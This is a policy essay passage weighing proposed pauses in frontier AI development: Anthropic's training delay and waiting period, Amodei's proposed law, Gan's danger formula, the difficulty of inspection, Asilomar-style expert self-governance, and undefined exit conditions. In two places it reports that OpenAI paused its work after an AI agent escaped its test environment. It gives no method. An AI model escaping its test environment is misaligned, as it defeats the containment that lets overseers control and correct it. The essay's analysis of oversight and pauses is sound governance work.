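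In the model, if the leader waits before using new AI models for research while the follower keeps racing, the risk from the leader's own AI falls but the risk for the world rises. The delay slows the leader mostly in the later stages, when a less careful rival can catch up at a dangerous level of capability. If this is right, Amodei's waiting period could backfire without some restraint from China.

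Inspectors would need to be able to recognise forbidden work. Korzekwa points out that the building of a nuclear power station is easy to detect early, but a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Inspection is also politically difficult. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security. Gan does not include this risk in his monitoring costs, so his example may be too optimistic.

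### Money, and what a pause could study

The commercial stakes are larger than in any of the historical cases. Amodei complained in the same interview that even mild proposals had set trillions of dollars of capital against him. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment, and said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

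Korzekwa's cases are somewhat reassuring, because norms backed by enforceable rules held back technologies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. He suspects that a drug company might not have survived if it had infected volunteers in defiance of regulators. But he expects companies to capture the profits of AI more easily than anyone could capture the benefits of geoengineering, so the temptation to go ahead is stronger. A limit that binds every company would at least remove the fear of falling behind a rival.

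Without such a limit, a company can persuade itself to continue. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, supposes that Anthropic sees an 80 percent chance of a good outcome if it leads and a 60 percent chance if someone else does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome. The reasoning is sound if the estimates are right, but every company could believe that it is the careful one, and then they would all continue.

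A harder objection is that nobody has an agreed test for when a model is understood, whereas the Comet's investigators could put a cabin in a tank and test it until it burst. Lifland thinks contested judgements about whether to block a model are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment, and his group would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. The best answer to the objection is that engineers and biologists often resumed work under cautious rules before they had a full theory. AI developers could do the same, but only if they had some evidence that the precautions cover the real danger, which the Comet's engineers lacked in March 1954.

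The remaining objection is that researchers must have advanced models before they can study them. Amodei raised this objection to the 2023 letter but now thinks it is much weaker, because current models are a "gold mine of insight". Researchers could still study these models during a pause on training new ones, but they would not learn how stronger models behave, which is what people most want to know.

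Gan's formula for the danger at any moment shows what is at stake in this disagreement:

danger = (*h* + *kv*) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of using models at the present level, *v* is the speed of progress, *k* is the added danger of moving into unknown territory, and *S* is accumulated safety knowledge. A pause sets *v* to zero, which immediately removes the danger of moving into unknown territory, while research continues to raise *S*. In Gan's example, a year of ordinary safety research multiplies the danger at every later level by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36.

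However, the example assumes that safety research is equally productive at every level of capability. If researchers soon ran out of things to learn from existing models, *S* would stop rising, and a longer pause would achieve little. Nobody knows when that would happen. Amodei thinks there is plenty to learn now, which supports a pause of some length more than he seems to acknowledge.

### Experts who set their own terms

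Some critics reject Asilomar as a model, however well it worked, because the scientists who wanted to do the research decided which dangers counted. Science for the People made this complaint in 1975. Forty years later *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay on gene editing by Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, repeated it and argued for involving the public before experts had defined the problem.

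The criticism applies with more force to AI. Most of the biologists at Asilomar had careers at stake but no companies, whereas the main proposals of 2026 come from the heads of two firms that sell the technology. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes several of Amodei's ideas but considers the standard Anthropic sets for the industry woefully inadequate. However, both firms say that society should decide, and Amodei is asking for legislation. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness.

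The citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, produced workable rules for gene splicing. This is evidence that outsiders can judge such technical questions, contrary to what defenders of expert control would say. However, the board was able to borrow most of its rules from the NIH, and no comparable set exists for AI.

### Who could enforce a stop, and what would end it

| Proposal | What stops | Who could enforce it | What ends it |
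|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining of one model | Anthropic | Its own satisfaction with security and alignment |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a new model in capability research | Anthropic | 14 days pass |
| Amodei's proposed law | The same, at all leading American companies | A government agency | 60 to 90 days pass, unless the agency extends them |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Progress beyond an agreed level | Not stated | Proof of adequate safeguards |
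| Lifland's pause | AI research and development | The American government, then China's too | High confidence in safe methods, or failed talks |

Unlike most of the engineers in the historical cases, the AI companies are mainly responding to a danger they foresee. Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay, while OpenAI's pause in September followed an escape that hurt nobody.

For now, the companies mostly enforce their own promises. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic has begun to admit could tell the public if the company broke a promise, much like the independent checkers that British bridge engineering adopted after 1973. But the bridge checkers could also veto a design, while the evaluators Amodei describes verify and report. He would give the government the power to block training. It may already have some of that power in practice. Parekh writes that in June the American government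 took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. However, stopping sales is easier than stopping training, because customers notice at once.

A pause also harms people outside the industry. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, every year of delay leads to a great many deaths, unless it prevents a disaster that would have killed more people. By this reasoning, a six-week delay in training one model while other research continues does very little harm, but it also gains very little time.

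The exit conditions are the least developed part of the proposals. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. That is better than a fixed date, but Anthropic has not said what would satisfy it. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, which also leaves the required standard undefined. Pachocki's milestone would be a real exit condition once somebody specified it. The engineers at Tacoma specified theirs by setting the wind speed in which their new deck had to stay steady.
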